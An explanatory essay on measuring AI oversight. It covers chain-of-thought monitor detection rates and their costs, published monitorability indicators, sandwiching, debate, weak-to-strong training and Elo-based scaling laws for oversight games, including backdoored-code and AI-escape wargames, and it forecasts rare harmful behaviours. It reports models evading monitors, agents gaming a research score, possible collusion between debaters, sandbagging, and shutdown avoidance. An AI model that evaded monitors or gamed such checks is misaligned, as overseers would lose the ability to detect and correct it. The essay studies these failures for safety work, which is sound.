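Suppose a company runs a model one million times and 100 of those runs are harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of the harmful runs, missing 10, and flags 5% of the harmless ones, raising about 50,000 false alarms. Only about one alert in 560 is real, even though the monitor's g-mean² is 0.90 × 0.95, or 0.855. The score doesn't reflect how rare harmful runs are, and the cost of reviewing alerts depends heavily on that.

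If each alert takes a person five minutes to review, the company spends about 4,200 hours on reviews, or 46 hours for every harmful run it catches. If detection falls to 60% on the next model, the monitor misses 40 harmful runs instead of 10. Reviewing takes just as long, because nearly all of the time goes on false alarms, so each catch takes about 70 hours. The company may not notice the decline, because the number of alerts drops by only 30 out of roughly 50,000. To find out, it would have to plant known cases of misbehaviour, as OpenAI's tests do.

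It could try to recover the lost catches by making the monitor more sensitive. If that restored 90% detection but doubled the false-alarm rate to 10%, reviewers would have about 50,000 extra alerts to read for 30 more catches. But a person doesn't have to read every alert. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if the software can easily discard a flagged step and have the model try again. This saves staff time but uses more computing power, and running the monitor already uses a good deal. OpenAI says that monitoring all of Astra's work with external tools, for outside customers as well as staff, comes at "significant compute cost".

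A company can also keep the reasoning readable by accepting a weaker or slower model, a sacrifice called the *monitorability tax*. Korbak and colleagues suggest that if monitorability declines during training, a developer might use a snapshot saved before the decline, which means giving up whatever the model learned afterwards. It might also reject a more efficient design, or have the model write more, because longer reasoning is easier to monitor. If that meant three times as many tokens, customers would wait longer for answers and the reasoning would cost about three times as much to produce. For Astra, longer reasoning would probably recover much of the lost monitorability, but not on the tests where the gap persisted at greater lengths.

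*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes an attempt to reduce the tax through training. The training is meant to make even the least readable reasoning easier to monitor and preserve the model's useful abilities, without teaching the model to write reasoning that only looks monitorable. To help prevent that, the model gets no direct feedback from a monitor during training, so it doesn't learn which monitor to evade. The paper acknowledges that no training objective can guarantee success.

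Korbak and colleagues allow that a developer might reasonably train on a model's reasoning if doing so made the model far better behaved and only slightly harder to monitor.

### Would published figures reveal a decline in time?

Davies and Bearman, in the version of their paper that appeared in November 2026, propose that developers regularly publish five indicators.

| Indicator | What a developer would provide |
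|---|---|
| Access | Raw reasoning and relevant details of the model's design, for qualified outsiders |
| Naturalness | Average readability of the reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 4 |
| Faithfulness | Results of several tests of whether the text reflects the calculation behind the answer |
| Detection | Share of harmful acts that the monitoring system misses |
| Uplift | How much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with actions alone |

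A check of what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already publish found that all three report uplift in full and the other four items in part, but they use different tests, so outsiders can't compare the companies' figures. Access matters because it lets someone else check the rest. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026), however, the monitor had only a summary of the reasoning for three Claude models. If a monitor misses something in that case, the model or the summary may have left it out.

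Davies and Bearman suggest publishing figures every quarter or with each new model, but figures that come out with a model can't warn the public before its release. OpenAI published its results for Astra on the day it began releasing the model, which was already in use inside the company. The developer would know sooner, as would the outside evaluators whom Davies and Bearman recommend having work within the company for a deeper audit. They also want developers to report faithfulness before and after post-training, which could show a developer that a training method was damaging the reasoning while there was still time to change it.

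An earlier warning might come from *opaque serial depth*, a measure that Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research want developers to report. Davies and Bearman quote its definition as the longest computation a model can do without interpretable intermediate steps. Since this depends largely on the model's design, a developer could estimate it before paying for a training run. But it is only an upper limit on what a model could do unseen, and doesn't show how much of that the model has learned to do. Astra's control over its reasoning increased during training, which a figure calculated from the design would not have shown.

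*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls for methods to find out which dangerous things a model can do without written reasoning. A safety case based on monitoring would need such methods because a monitor could score well on all of OpenAI's tests and still miss a harmful act that the model can carry out without writing out its reasoning.

Davies and Bearman accept that publishing a decline doesn't prevent it, and that OpenAI released Astra despite the results. They hope that publication will make a decline embarrassing, and that companies will be more willing to pay for readable reasoning if they can see their rivals paying too.

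### One layer among several

OpenAI replies to the concern about Astra that it never relied mainly on the monitor. Its *Safety overview* (2026) treats the model's good behaviour as the main protection and monitoring as "an additional layer". The company judged Astra better behaved than Sol, partly because Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. It added that its evidence of Astra evading monitors came largely from tests in which researchers had told the model to. Its tests also suggest that many highly destructive acts would be obvious from the model's actions alone. Sandbagging would be much harder to spot that way.

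Better behaviour can make up for a weaker monitor, within limits. If harmful acts become half as common while the share the monitor misses rises from 10% to 20%, the same number go undetected. If the share missed rises to 40%, twice as many go undetected as before.

The layers may also be less separate than they sound, because developers use monitors to judge behaviour. If a monitor's detection rate fell from 90% to 60%, it would raise a third fewer correct flags even if the model behaved as before. If correct flags halved alongside that drop in detection, misbehaviour would have fallen by only a quarter. This may not have happened with Astra, whose actions were easier to interpret than Sol's, but developers can't tell from a count of flags unless they separately measure how much the monitor misses.

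OpenAI expects that a few more declines like this one would make it much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It has said it will not accept a decline beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. One alternative it is investigating is monitoring a model's internal activations, a method Taylor considered too immature.

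## Can a weaker overseer's success against a stronger model be measured?

OpenAI could measure how much its monitor missed because its researchers knew the right answers, and in some tests had added the telltale hint themselves. Testing an overseer on work it can't judge is harder, because somebody still has to know whether its verdict was correct. A developer also can't test its overseers on a model that doesn't exist yet. Researchers get around both problems by using an existing gap in ability, such as the one between laypeople and experts or between a small model and a large one.

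### Laypeople, a chatbot and an answer key

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from AI, proposed an experimental design known as *sandwiching*. Researchers choose a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model by questioning or training it, without consulting experts or anything experts have written. When the non-experts are satisfied, experts grade the result. If non-experts could regularly do almost as well as experts this way, their method might also work where there are no experts to ask. Cotra's example was to test whether people with no medical training could get sound medical advice from GPT-3, with doctors looking only at the end.

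Bowman, Hyun and colleagues tried a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). They used multiple-choice questions, so an answer key could replace the experts. Some were exam questions from MMLU, which often require specialised knowledge. Others were each about a 5,000-word story that participants had only five minutes to consult. On the exam questions, people scored 57% alone and 75% when they could question a chatbot, while the chatbot's best score without them was 66%. On the story questions, people scored 49% alone and 77% with the chatbot, whose best score without them was 67%. Published estimates put experts at 90% on the exam questions and unhurried readers at about 94% on the story questions.

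A person and a chatbot together did better than either alone, but the results come from only four people for each task. The researchers left out a fifth person from each group who had beaten the chatbot unaided, because that left no gap to study. Participants also learned the correct answer after every question, which an overseer of a superhuman model never would. Even on the exam questions where the group's combined vote had the highest confidence, it was wrong about a fifth of the time.

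The gain may simply have come from people answering by themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise taking the chatbot's word for it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that people were less likely to get an exam question right if they exchanged more than one message with the chatbot about it. That pattern fits this explanation, but people may also just have talked longer about harder questions.

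That strategy can produce a large gain without any skill at catching the model's mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person knows the answer to 30% of the questions, and that the chatbot gets 60% right whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 72%, twelve points more than the chatbot alone. With a chatbot that gets 95% right, the same person adds only a point and a half. A company that measured the twelve-point gain and assumed it would carry over to a more accurate model would therefore overestimate what the person adds.

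Recchia and colleagues then ran their own tests with questions that were hard for the participants. In the first, 192 people could question GPT-4. They knew it was right most of the time, and its actual accuracy was 75%. Half first read arguments for both possible answers. Reading them made no difference overall but helped when the model was wrong. In the second test, people checked the model's claims online and became more confident in its answers, even when those answers were wrong.

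*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) brings sandwiching closer to real work. Non-experts guide a model as it writes a plan for a piece of software, and an expert evaluator judges how well the plan matches what they wanted. But the design still depends on that expert, and once a model surpasses the best experts, nobody can judge the result. Even before then, sandwiching would miss any mistake the experts would also make.

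### Does it help to hear the other side?

Questioning a chatbot is about the simplest form of oversight. *Debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, gives the overseer more help. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, a person or a weaker model decides which is right, and training rewards the winner. A shopkeeper judging a doubtful tax deduction only has to recognise the flaw in the argument for it once the other model points it out. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains that the method assumes defending a true answer is easier than defending a false one.

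Mathematicians have found conditions under which this is true. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes a version of debate in which an honest debater needs only a practical amount of computing power, and a dishonest one gains nothing from having exponentially more. But a dishonest debater might make a persuasive argument that is too convoluted for the judge to evaluate, and a judge with predictable biases could let the wrong side win.

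Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with human judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical developments, and the judges chose which of two statements was true. About half the judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Across five experiments with 507 people, the basic debate raised individual judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, where guessing would score 50%. Weighted voting among several judges did best, reaching 65.3%.

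Accuracy didn't improve when a single model argued for one answer, an arrangement called *consultancy*. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that this is much like a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer. Consultancy may be an unfairly weak baseline, though, because the researchers made the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who trusts it will often be wrong.

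Carro and colleagues found that judges who felt very confident after a debate were more often right. But in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), where the debates exploited known human biases, the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance. These judges could answer most of the questions correctly before the debate began, so they had little room to improve. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes earlier evidence that stronger debaters make AI judges only modestly more accurate.

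Elasky and colleagues may have identified when debate works. In their version, one model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. The proposer argues for its own answer, so the comparison with consultancy is fairer. The critic helped a weaker AI judge in three of five pairings of models, raising its score by about 7 to 16 points, and made no difference in the other two. It helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

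Most of the gain came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions, which is useful in training because approving a wrong solution teaches the model that faulty work is acceptable. A single critique worked about as well as a full debate and cost less. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could check before deployment whether its critic outperforms its judge and whether the judge verifies what the critic says. This check would require problems with known answers, and Elasky and colleagues found that most existing benchmarks were either too easy for current models or had unreliable answer keys. If the debaters were more capable than every expert, researchers would have trouble telling whether the judge had picked the right side.

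### Learning from a weaker teacher

Developers also use overseers' judgments to train models. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when those judgments come from a much weaker source. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a large model on those labels, mistakes included. The large model could learn the mistakes too, but it has already learned a great deal in pre-training and may need the labels only to identify the task.

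They measured success as the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is what the large model scores after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has closed half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means that it did as well as it would have if trained on correct answers.

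The results depended heavily on the task. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when taught by a model at the level of GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also encouraged it to keep its own confident answers even when they differed from the teacher's. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the weakest teachers, but could recover over 40% when the teacher was closer to them in size. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is discouraging because developers use this kind of prediction to train chatbots.

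In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues returned to chatbot preferences in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, using a student of about 4 billion weights and a teacher of half a billion. Two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, but their second-best worsened results on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was half a point, which could have been noise.

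The 0.97 result depended on having the correct answers, which are needed to calculate a PGR. The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked and receive a PGR for each. Some agents gamed the score. On mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the student to choose it, bypassing the teacher. The researchers disqualified such entries, but even without gaming, the search relies on a score that would not be available for a model more capable than human experts. The experiment shows that good methods exist for this pair of models, but not how an overseer without the answers could tell them from bad ones.

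Burns and colleagues had found the same problem on a smaller scale. When the gap between teacher and student was large, students often improved early in training and then got worse as they absorbed the teacher's errors. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points, but finding that point required the correct answers.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists several explanations for why students outperform their teachers, including the student's greater capacity and stopping training before the student has learned all the teacher's mistakes. If stopping early is what matters, success depends on a choice that a real overseer would have to make without correct answers to check against. The teacher's quality also limits how well the student can do, according to *The Capabilities and Limitations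 of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025). *Trust Functions* (2026) adds that a teacher's confident errors do far more damage when the new examples differ from the familiar ones, as they probably would in work that no human has managed to do.

The test may also be too easy in two ways that Burns and colleagues describe. GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of text by people who were good at these tasks, so the weak teacher only had to bring out knowledge GPT-4 already had. Superhuman knowledge would not appear in human examples, so it might be harder to bring out. A superhuman model would also have detailed knowledge of people, and might learn to predict what its human overseer would say instead of what is true. GPT-4 was much less likely to have learned the typical mistakes of a small model, so the experiment could easily miss this failure.

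### Turning wins into ratings

To plan ahead, a developer needs to know how quickly oversight gets worse as the gap widens. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this with games between an overseer and an opponent that tries to get past it. They had up to 14 models play both roles and converted the win rates into *Elo ratings*, the system that chess players use. The overseer's chance of winning is

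p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

where E_G is the overseer's rating and E_H is the opponent's. (The letters stand for "Guard" and "Houdini".) Equal ratings give 50%. An overseer that is 200 points behind wins about 24% of the time, and one that is 400 points behind wins about 9%. The researchers worked backwards from this formula to find the ratings that best fitted the observed wins. Each model has one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, because it may be better at one role than the other.

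They then compared these ratings with each model's general capability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by how people rate their answers. They expected a curve with three phases. Below some level of general capability, a model can't play the game at all, so a small improvement doesn't help. Above that level, skill rises in a straight line, then eventually levels off because the model has nothing more to learn.

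A simple counting game shows why. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The player who goes first can always win by bringing the total to 1, then 6, 11, 16 and 21. Once models had found the best strategy, further capability made no difference, and their ratings levelled off.

The four games meant to represent oversight gave different results:

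| Game | The overseer's job | Ratings as general capability rises | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Overseers improve, debaters stay level | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Five players must identify the one secretly working against them | Both improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Decide whether a program contains a hidden fault | Both improve, opponents faster | 10.0% |
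| Wargames | Keep a fictional company's AI from escaping | Overseers improve, opponents stay roughly level | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is barely better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. In the other games, a player acting at random almost never wins, so debate's large lead over them doesn't by itself show that debate works better. The debate judges also couldn't see the article that some of the questions were about. Some of the benefit may therefore come from debaters quoting evidence the judge lacked, which is easier than helping a judge follow reasoning beyond its ability.

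Backdoor code has the most worrying trend, since opponents improve faster than overseers. The more capable opponents were better at writing backdoors that worked, but their working backdoors were no more likely to escape the overseer than those of weaker opponents. A future model that also became better at hiding backdoors would be harder to oversee than this trend suggests.

All four percentages are projections, because no game in the study had a 400-point gap. The models' Chatbot Arena scores ranged from 1103 to 1377, a spread of 274 points. The estimates hold only if the fitted lines stay straight beyond the data. In the backdoor code game, even the strongest opponents barely won half their games against the weakest overseers.

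### Is it better to oversee in stages?

The estimates also assume that the developer can split the gap into smaller steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly more capable one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Engels and colleagues call this *nested scalable oversight*. Burns and colleagues had tried a similar approach in training, where each model taught a slightly larger one. This helped on chess, where wide gaps had done the most harm, but only a little on language tasks and not at all on chatbot preferences.

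The mathematics is simplest if both roles gain one rating point for each point of general capability. Let D be the gap in general capability between the first overseer and the final model. Let L be the overseer's lead, meaning how far its rating exceeds that of an opponent with equal general capability. With n equal steps, the chance that every step succeeds is

(1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − L)/400)))^n

If the gap is 400 points and the overseer's lead is 300, a single step leaves the overseer 100 points behind, and it wins 36% of the time. With two steps, each overseer faces a model only 200 points more capable, so its lead puts it 100 points ahead and it wins 64% of the time. The probability that both steps succeed is 0.64 × 0.64, or 41%.

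| Steps | Each step, with a 300-point lead | All steps, with a 300-point lead | Each step, with no lead | All steps, with no lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 64% | 41% | 24% | 6% |
| 3 | 72% | 38% | 32% | 3% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% | 36% | 2% |

An extra step makes every contest easier but adds another chance to fail. With a 400-point gap, going from one step to two narrows the gap in each contest by 200 points, while going from three to four narrows it by only 33. However small the steps become, the overseer with a 300-point lead can't win any single contest more than 85% of the time, which is its rate against an opponent of equal general capability. With no lead, that limit is 50%, so each added step is at least as likely to fail as to succeed. By the formula, two steps are better than one for a 400-point gap only if the overseer's lead is more than about 174 points.

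The number of steps should therefore depend on the kind of oversight. In Mafia, debate and wargames, overseers improve faster than their opponents, and Engels and colleagues find that more steps are worthwhile as the gap widens. In backdoor code, one step is best for small gaps and two for a middle range, but one is best again for wider gaps because the opponents have gained an advantage over the overseers.

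In the worked example, even the best choice fails more often than it succeeds. Engels and colleagues contrast oversight with nuclear power, where the American safety standard requires fewer than one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years. To reach even 95% success across a 400-point gap, an overseer would need a lead of around 830 points. At that success rate, if the developer had to repeat the process for every new generation of models and a failure could not be undone, the chance of having had no failures would drop below half after 14 generations.

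### What the games leave out

General capability is hard to put on a single scale, and chat ratings only approximate it. People may prefer an answer because it is friendly or well presented, so a model could gain 100 points without getting any better at finding or hiding faults in a program. Engels and colleagues suspect that this explains some of the irregularities in their counting game. A 400-point gap could therefore correspond to a large or quite small difference in the abilities that matter for oversight.

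The opponents were also playing a role. In the wargames, a third model decided what happened after each move, so the result depended partly on what that model treated as plausible in a story. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) raises a similar concern that debate experiments work only because current models argue truthfully or untruthfully when told to. A model pursuing its own aim might behave differently. Engels and colleagues assume in their experiment that debaters won't cooperate to deceive the judge, but they mention that two advanced debaters might.

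The calculation for several steps may be too pessimistic, because it counts one failed step as the failure of the whole process, when a developer might notice the failure and repeat the step. It also assumes the steps are independent, although models with similar blind spots would tend to fail together. However, it is too optimistic about what a win achieves, because finding a hidden fault shows that the other model misbehaved but doesn't make it a trustworthy overseer for the next step. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and didn't train any model on the outcome.

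For models that surpass every expert, games such as backdoor code have one advantage over sandwiching and weak-to-strong training. Researchers know which programs they had a model tamper with, so they don't need an expert to check the overseer's answers. A developer could run the same test with programs that no person understands. But it would cover only the kinds of fault that somebody had thought to request, and it would rely on the untrusted model to hide them as well as it could. If the model held back, the overseer would score better in the test than it would against the same model in real use.

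## Can results on today's models be carried over to the next generation?

Engels and colleagues had to extend their lines beyond the strongest models they tested. A developer that wants to predict how a safety measure will work on its next model has to do the same. It applies the measure to a series of existing models, runs the same test on each and plots the results against capability. Then it fits a curve and reads off the value at the next model's expected capability.

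Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has tried one monitor on five models that score between 100 and 140 on a capability index, and expects its next model to score 150. A straight line fits the monitor's results well:

share caught (%) = 92.2 − 0.15 × (capability − 120)

But perhaps models that score above about 148 can plan their misbehaviour without writing any of it down. A curve with a threshold at that point subtracts a further term from the line:

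60 / (1 + e^((148 − capability)/1.5))

This term is almost zero well below 148 and almost 60 well above it.

| Capability | Share caught in tests | Straight line | Curve with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| 110 | 94% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| 120 | 92% | 92.2% | 92.2% |
| 130 | 91% | 90.7% | 90.7% |
| 140 | 89% | 89.2% | 88.9% |
| 150 | not yet known | 87.7% | 40.2% |

Both curves fit all five results to within 0.3 percentage points, yet their predictions for the sixth differ by 47 points. A statistician would normally choose the line because it is simpler, but its simplicity is not evidence that the threshold doesn't exist.

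Some apparent thresholds come from how people measure success. Suppose a model must get ten steps right to complete a harmful task. If its success rate on each step rises from 60% to 70%, 80% and 90% over four generations, its success rate on the whole task rises from 0.6% to 3%, 11% and 35%. Someone who tested the first model fifty times would probably see no successes, and would then be surprised by the last model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests using larger test sets and taking many more samples from each model, because a model that usually fails a task will often get it right at least once. But the paper also points out that people usually care about the whole task, and that researchers may only work out which smoother quantity to track after the jump.

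A developer can also try to make a model cross a threshold early. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, describes a method that Snell and colleagues published in 2024. Training models on a particular task makes the ability to do it appear in less capable models than it otherwise would. With this method, developers can use only small models to predict whether an ability will appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. In the invented example, the company could train its fifth model to plan without writing the plan down and see whether the monitor still caught it.

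### Do safety scores simply follow capability?

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined in *Safetywashing* how far existing safety benchmarks measure anything other than general ability. They combined 26 chat models' scores on twelve capability benchmarks into a single capability score using *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the twelve benchmark scores. For each safety benchmark, they then calculated the rank correlation between the models' capability and safety scores. The correlation is 1 if both scores put the models in the same order, −1 if one order reverses the other, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

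| What a good score means | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| People prefer its replies in Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Its confidence matches its accuracy | 0.20 |
| It resists jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| It doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
| It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

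Scores on about half the benchmarks closely followed model capability. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when someone presents a gain on such a benchmark as progress in safety, since a company could have made the same gain by training a bigger model.

A benchmark with this flaw can still be useful for forecasting. If moral knowledge has risen with capability so far, the next model will probably have more of it, and Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to work on problems that won't go away by themselves. A correlation near zero means that capability is little help in predicting the score, so a forecaster would need to know what the developer plans to do. A strongly negative one is a warning that things will get worse unless somebody acts. (For weapons knowledge that is true almost by definition, because the benchmark tests what a model knows.)

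These correlations are crude forecasts, though, because rank correlation uses only the order of the models. In the invented example, it is −1 for the first five models and stays at −1 whether the monitor catches 88% or 40% of the sixth model's misbehaviour. The study also compared finished models from different companies, each with its own safety training, so it can't isolate the effect of any one measure. To do that, a developer would have to test every model with and without the measure.

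Whether models appear safer as they become more capable can depend on the scoring rule and the choice of attack. Ren and colleagues found that capability had a correlation of 0.20 with one measure of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and 0.96 with another, the Brier score. The Brier score also rewards a model for being right more often, so it improves with capability even if the model's stated confidence is no more trustworthy. More capable models did slightly worse against the jailbreaks in that study, but Panfilov and colleagues later found that they were harder to jailbreak.

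Later tests have mostly found weak links between general capability and safety. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to take harmful actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10. A ten-model comparison by Ulurmak and Kurban was too small to determine whether capability and robustness are correlated.

Small samples can also produce trends that aren't there. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. Across seven models, two of the safety scores had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. More capable models also seemed worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation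 of −0.44 across 21 models, but the correlation was 0.07 among 19 models added later. A developer that fits a curve to its own last five models is relying on an even smaller sample than seven.

It helps to know what lies behind a trend. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tested how well models plan tasks for robots. Across 18 open models, the share of plans that were safe rose with model size, but only 0.45 times as fast as the share that would work at all. The safe share was roughly the product of two others:

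safe plans = workable plans × intention to be safe

The second factor hardly changed with size, so nearly all the improvement came from better planning. Suppose that factor stays at 50%. If workable plans rise from 40% to 80% of all plans, safe plans rise from 20% to 40%. Safe plans could never exceed 50%, even if every plan were workable, so a straight line through those figures would eventually predict too many.

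*SABER* (2026), a test of coding assistants, shows that a model can look safer because it is less capable. An older DeepSeek model did harm less often than its successor (72.4% against 79.6%), partly because it more often failed to find any way to do the task. Within the Qwen3.5 family, size made little difference. The harm rate was 78.6% for the model with 9 billion weights and 73.4% for the one with 397 billion.

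### What can a clean test rule out?

A trend in typical behaviour is of limited use if a single failure would be a disaster. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − p)^3000

This drops to 5% when p is about 0.1%. Had the true rate been any higher, a clean result would have come up less than one time in twenty, so the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is no more than about 0.1%. The general version, known as the *rule of three*, is

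highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 / number of clean tests

The 3 is there because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

A failure rate of 0.1% may be good enough for a model that a few hundred people will try, but in ten million uses it would mean 10,000 failures. To lower the bound to one expected failure in ten million uses, the developer would need to run 30 million tests without a failure.

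The tests also have to be independent. If the 3,000 tests are 100 questions, each reworded thirty times, the developer may have little more evidence than 100 tests would give, and the bound is closer to 3%. The grader also has to notice failures, and one that misses half of them doubles the bound. Most importantly, the bound holds only for the same model and the same kind of input. It doesn't cover an attacker who searches for the worst input, and tests of the old model don't count toward the bound for a new one.

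Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn more from a small sample. A model that refuses a question once might answer it on the thousandth try, so they measured the probability that each question would produce the harmful answer instead of recording a pass or a fail. Most of the danger comes from the few questions with the highest probabilities, and they found that those probabilities grow fairly regularly as the number of questions increases.

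To see how, write the highest probability in a sample as 10^(−k). The forecast assumes that k shrinks by the same factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. Imagine that the worst of 100 questions gets a harmful answer one time in 1,000, so k is 3, and the worst of 1,000 questions gets one 1% of the time, so k is 2. The factor is two-thirds. For the worst of 10,000 questions k should then be about 1.33, and for the worst of 100,000 about 0.89, which correspond to probabilities of 4.6% and 13%. The developer would expect to meet a question that works one time in eight, although nothing in its own sample worked more than one time in a hundred. (Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the sample, which is steadier than relying on two.)

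The researchers tested this on questions designed to extract instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 questions to 90,000, 86% of the results fell within a factor of ten of the true risk. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% of forecasts for the worst question were that close. About a third underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous error, while a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the whole sample underestimated it 72% of the time. The researchers also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose to do things like seek power or avoid shutdown under the worst of many different instructions, and were off by 5 percentage points on average.

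A forecast of 1% would count as right within a factor of ten if the truth were anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. A developer could still use such a rough forecast to judge whether to expect trouble in the first week of use or not for years. But the method works only if the questions in the sample resemble those in real use, and attackers change their questions when the old ones fail. Jones and colleagues also tested it only up to several hundred thousand questions, while widely used models receive billions a day. And both their method and the rule of three use a few uses of one model to estimate what will happen over many uses of that same model, so neither can predict how its successor will behave.

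### Predict first, then measure

A developer can check directly whether a forecast carries over to a newer model. It would keep the safety measure and the test unchanged, fit a curve to results from models released before some date, and write down a prediction with a margin of error before testing the newer models. Repeating this for several generations would show how often its forecasts held.

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, come close to this. They trained probes on the activations of 20 models from five families to detect six things, including false statements, jailbreaks and sycophancy. A probe's error was the chance that it ranked a random harmless example above a random harmful one, so guessing would give 0.5. With enough training examples, the error followed a simple law:

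error = A × N^(−α)

N is the model's size in billions of weights, and A and α are constants that depend on the model family and the task. For false statements in the Qwen2.5 family, A was 0.15 and α was 0.22, so each doubling in size cut the error by about 14%.

Wu and Wei then fitted their laws to the smaller models in a family and recorded a prediction for the next size up before measuring it. The prediction was within 0.02 of the actual error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. A straight line through the two largest models in the fit came within 0.02 in only 54%. Predictions improved when the laws were fitted to more models. In the Qwen2.5 family, 7 of 12 predictions were within 0.02 with three sizes in the fit, and 10 of 12 with six.

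So at least one safeguard improves predictably with model size. But these predictions were easier than the ones a developer has to make. Each Qwen2.5 model tested was only a little over twice the size of the one before, and all of them belong to the same generation. Other families improved at different rates, with each doubling in size cutting the error by 7% to 24%, so a company that changed its training methods might find that its old constants no longer applied. None of the models was trying to hide anything from the probe. Even a miss of 0.02 is sizeable for a good probe, since the error on the largest Qwen2.5 model was just 0.056.

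*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that forecasts across generations can go badly wrong. It forecast capability rather than the effect of a safety measure, but it used the right design, predicting each half-year's new models from those of the half-year before. An AI judge compared how new and old models had solved easy problems, and the researchers used its verdicts to estimate how the new models would do on hard problems. The method worked well, however, for models released in late 2025 and early 2026, with an average squared error of 0.26, against 1.37 for assuming that each new model was as good as the average old one.

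The same method failed for mathematics in early 2025, when the first reasoning models appeared in the study. The method underestimated all five. Its squared error was 6.20 for the reasoning models, compared with 0.24 for the three ordinary models released in the same period. Hiding the written reasoning from the judge only reduced the error to 3.37. A safety team using this method to decide how much protection the new models needed would have chosen too little, with only a partial warning from the method's earlier record.

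*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a similar shortcut for studies of how much a model helps people do harm. These studies can take months, longer than the gap between some model versions. Developers would fit an equation that uses a model's benchmark scores to predict how much it would help. They would rely on the equation for minor new versions and run human trials only as spot checks or when a forecast crosses a danger threshold. That seems reasonable for minor updates, but a developer should still run the full trial for a bigger change, such as the reasoning models of early 2025.

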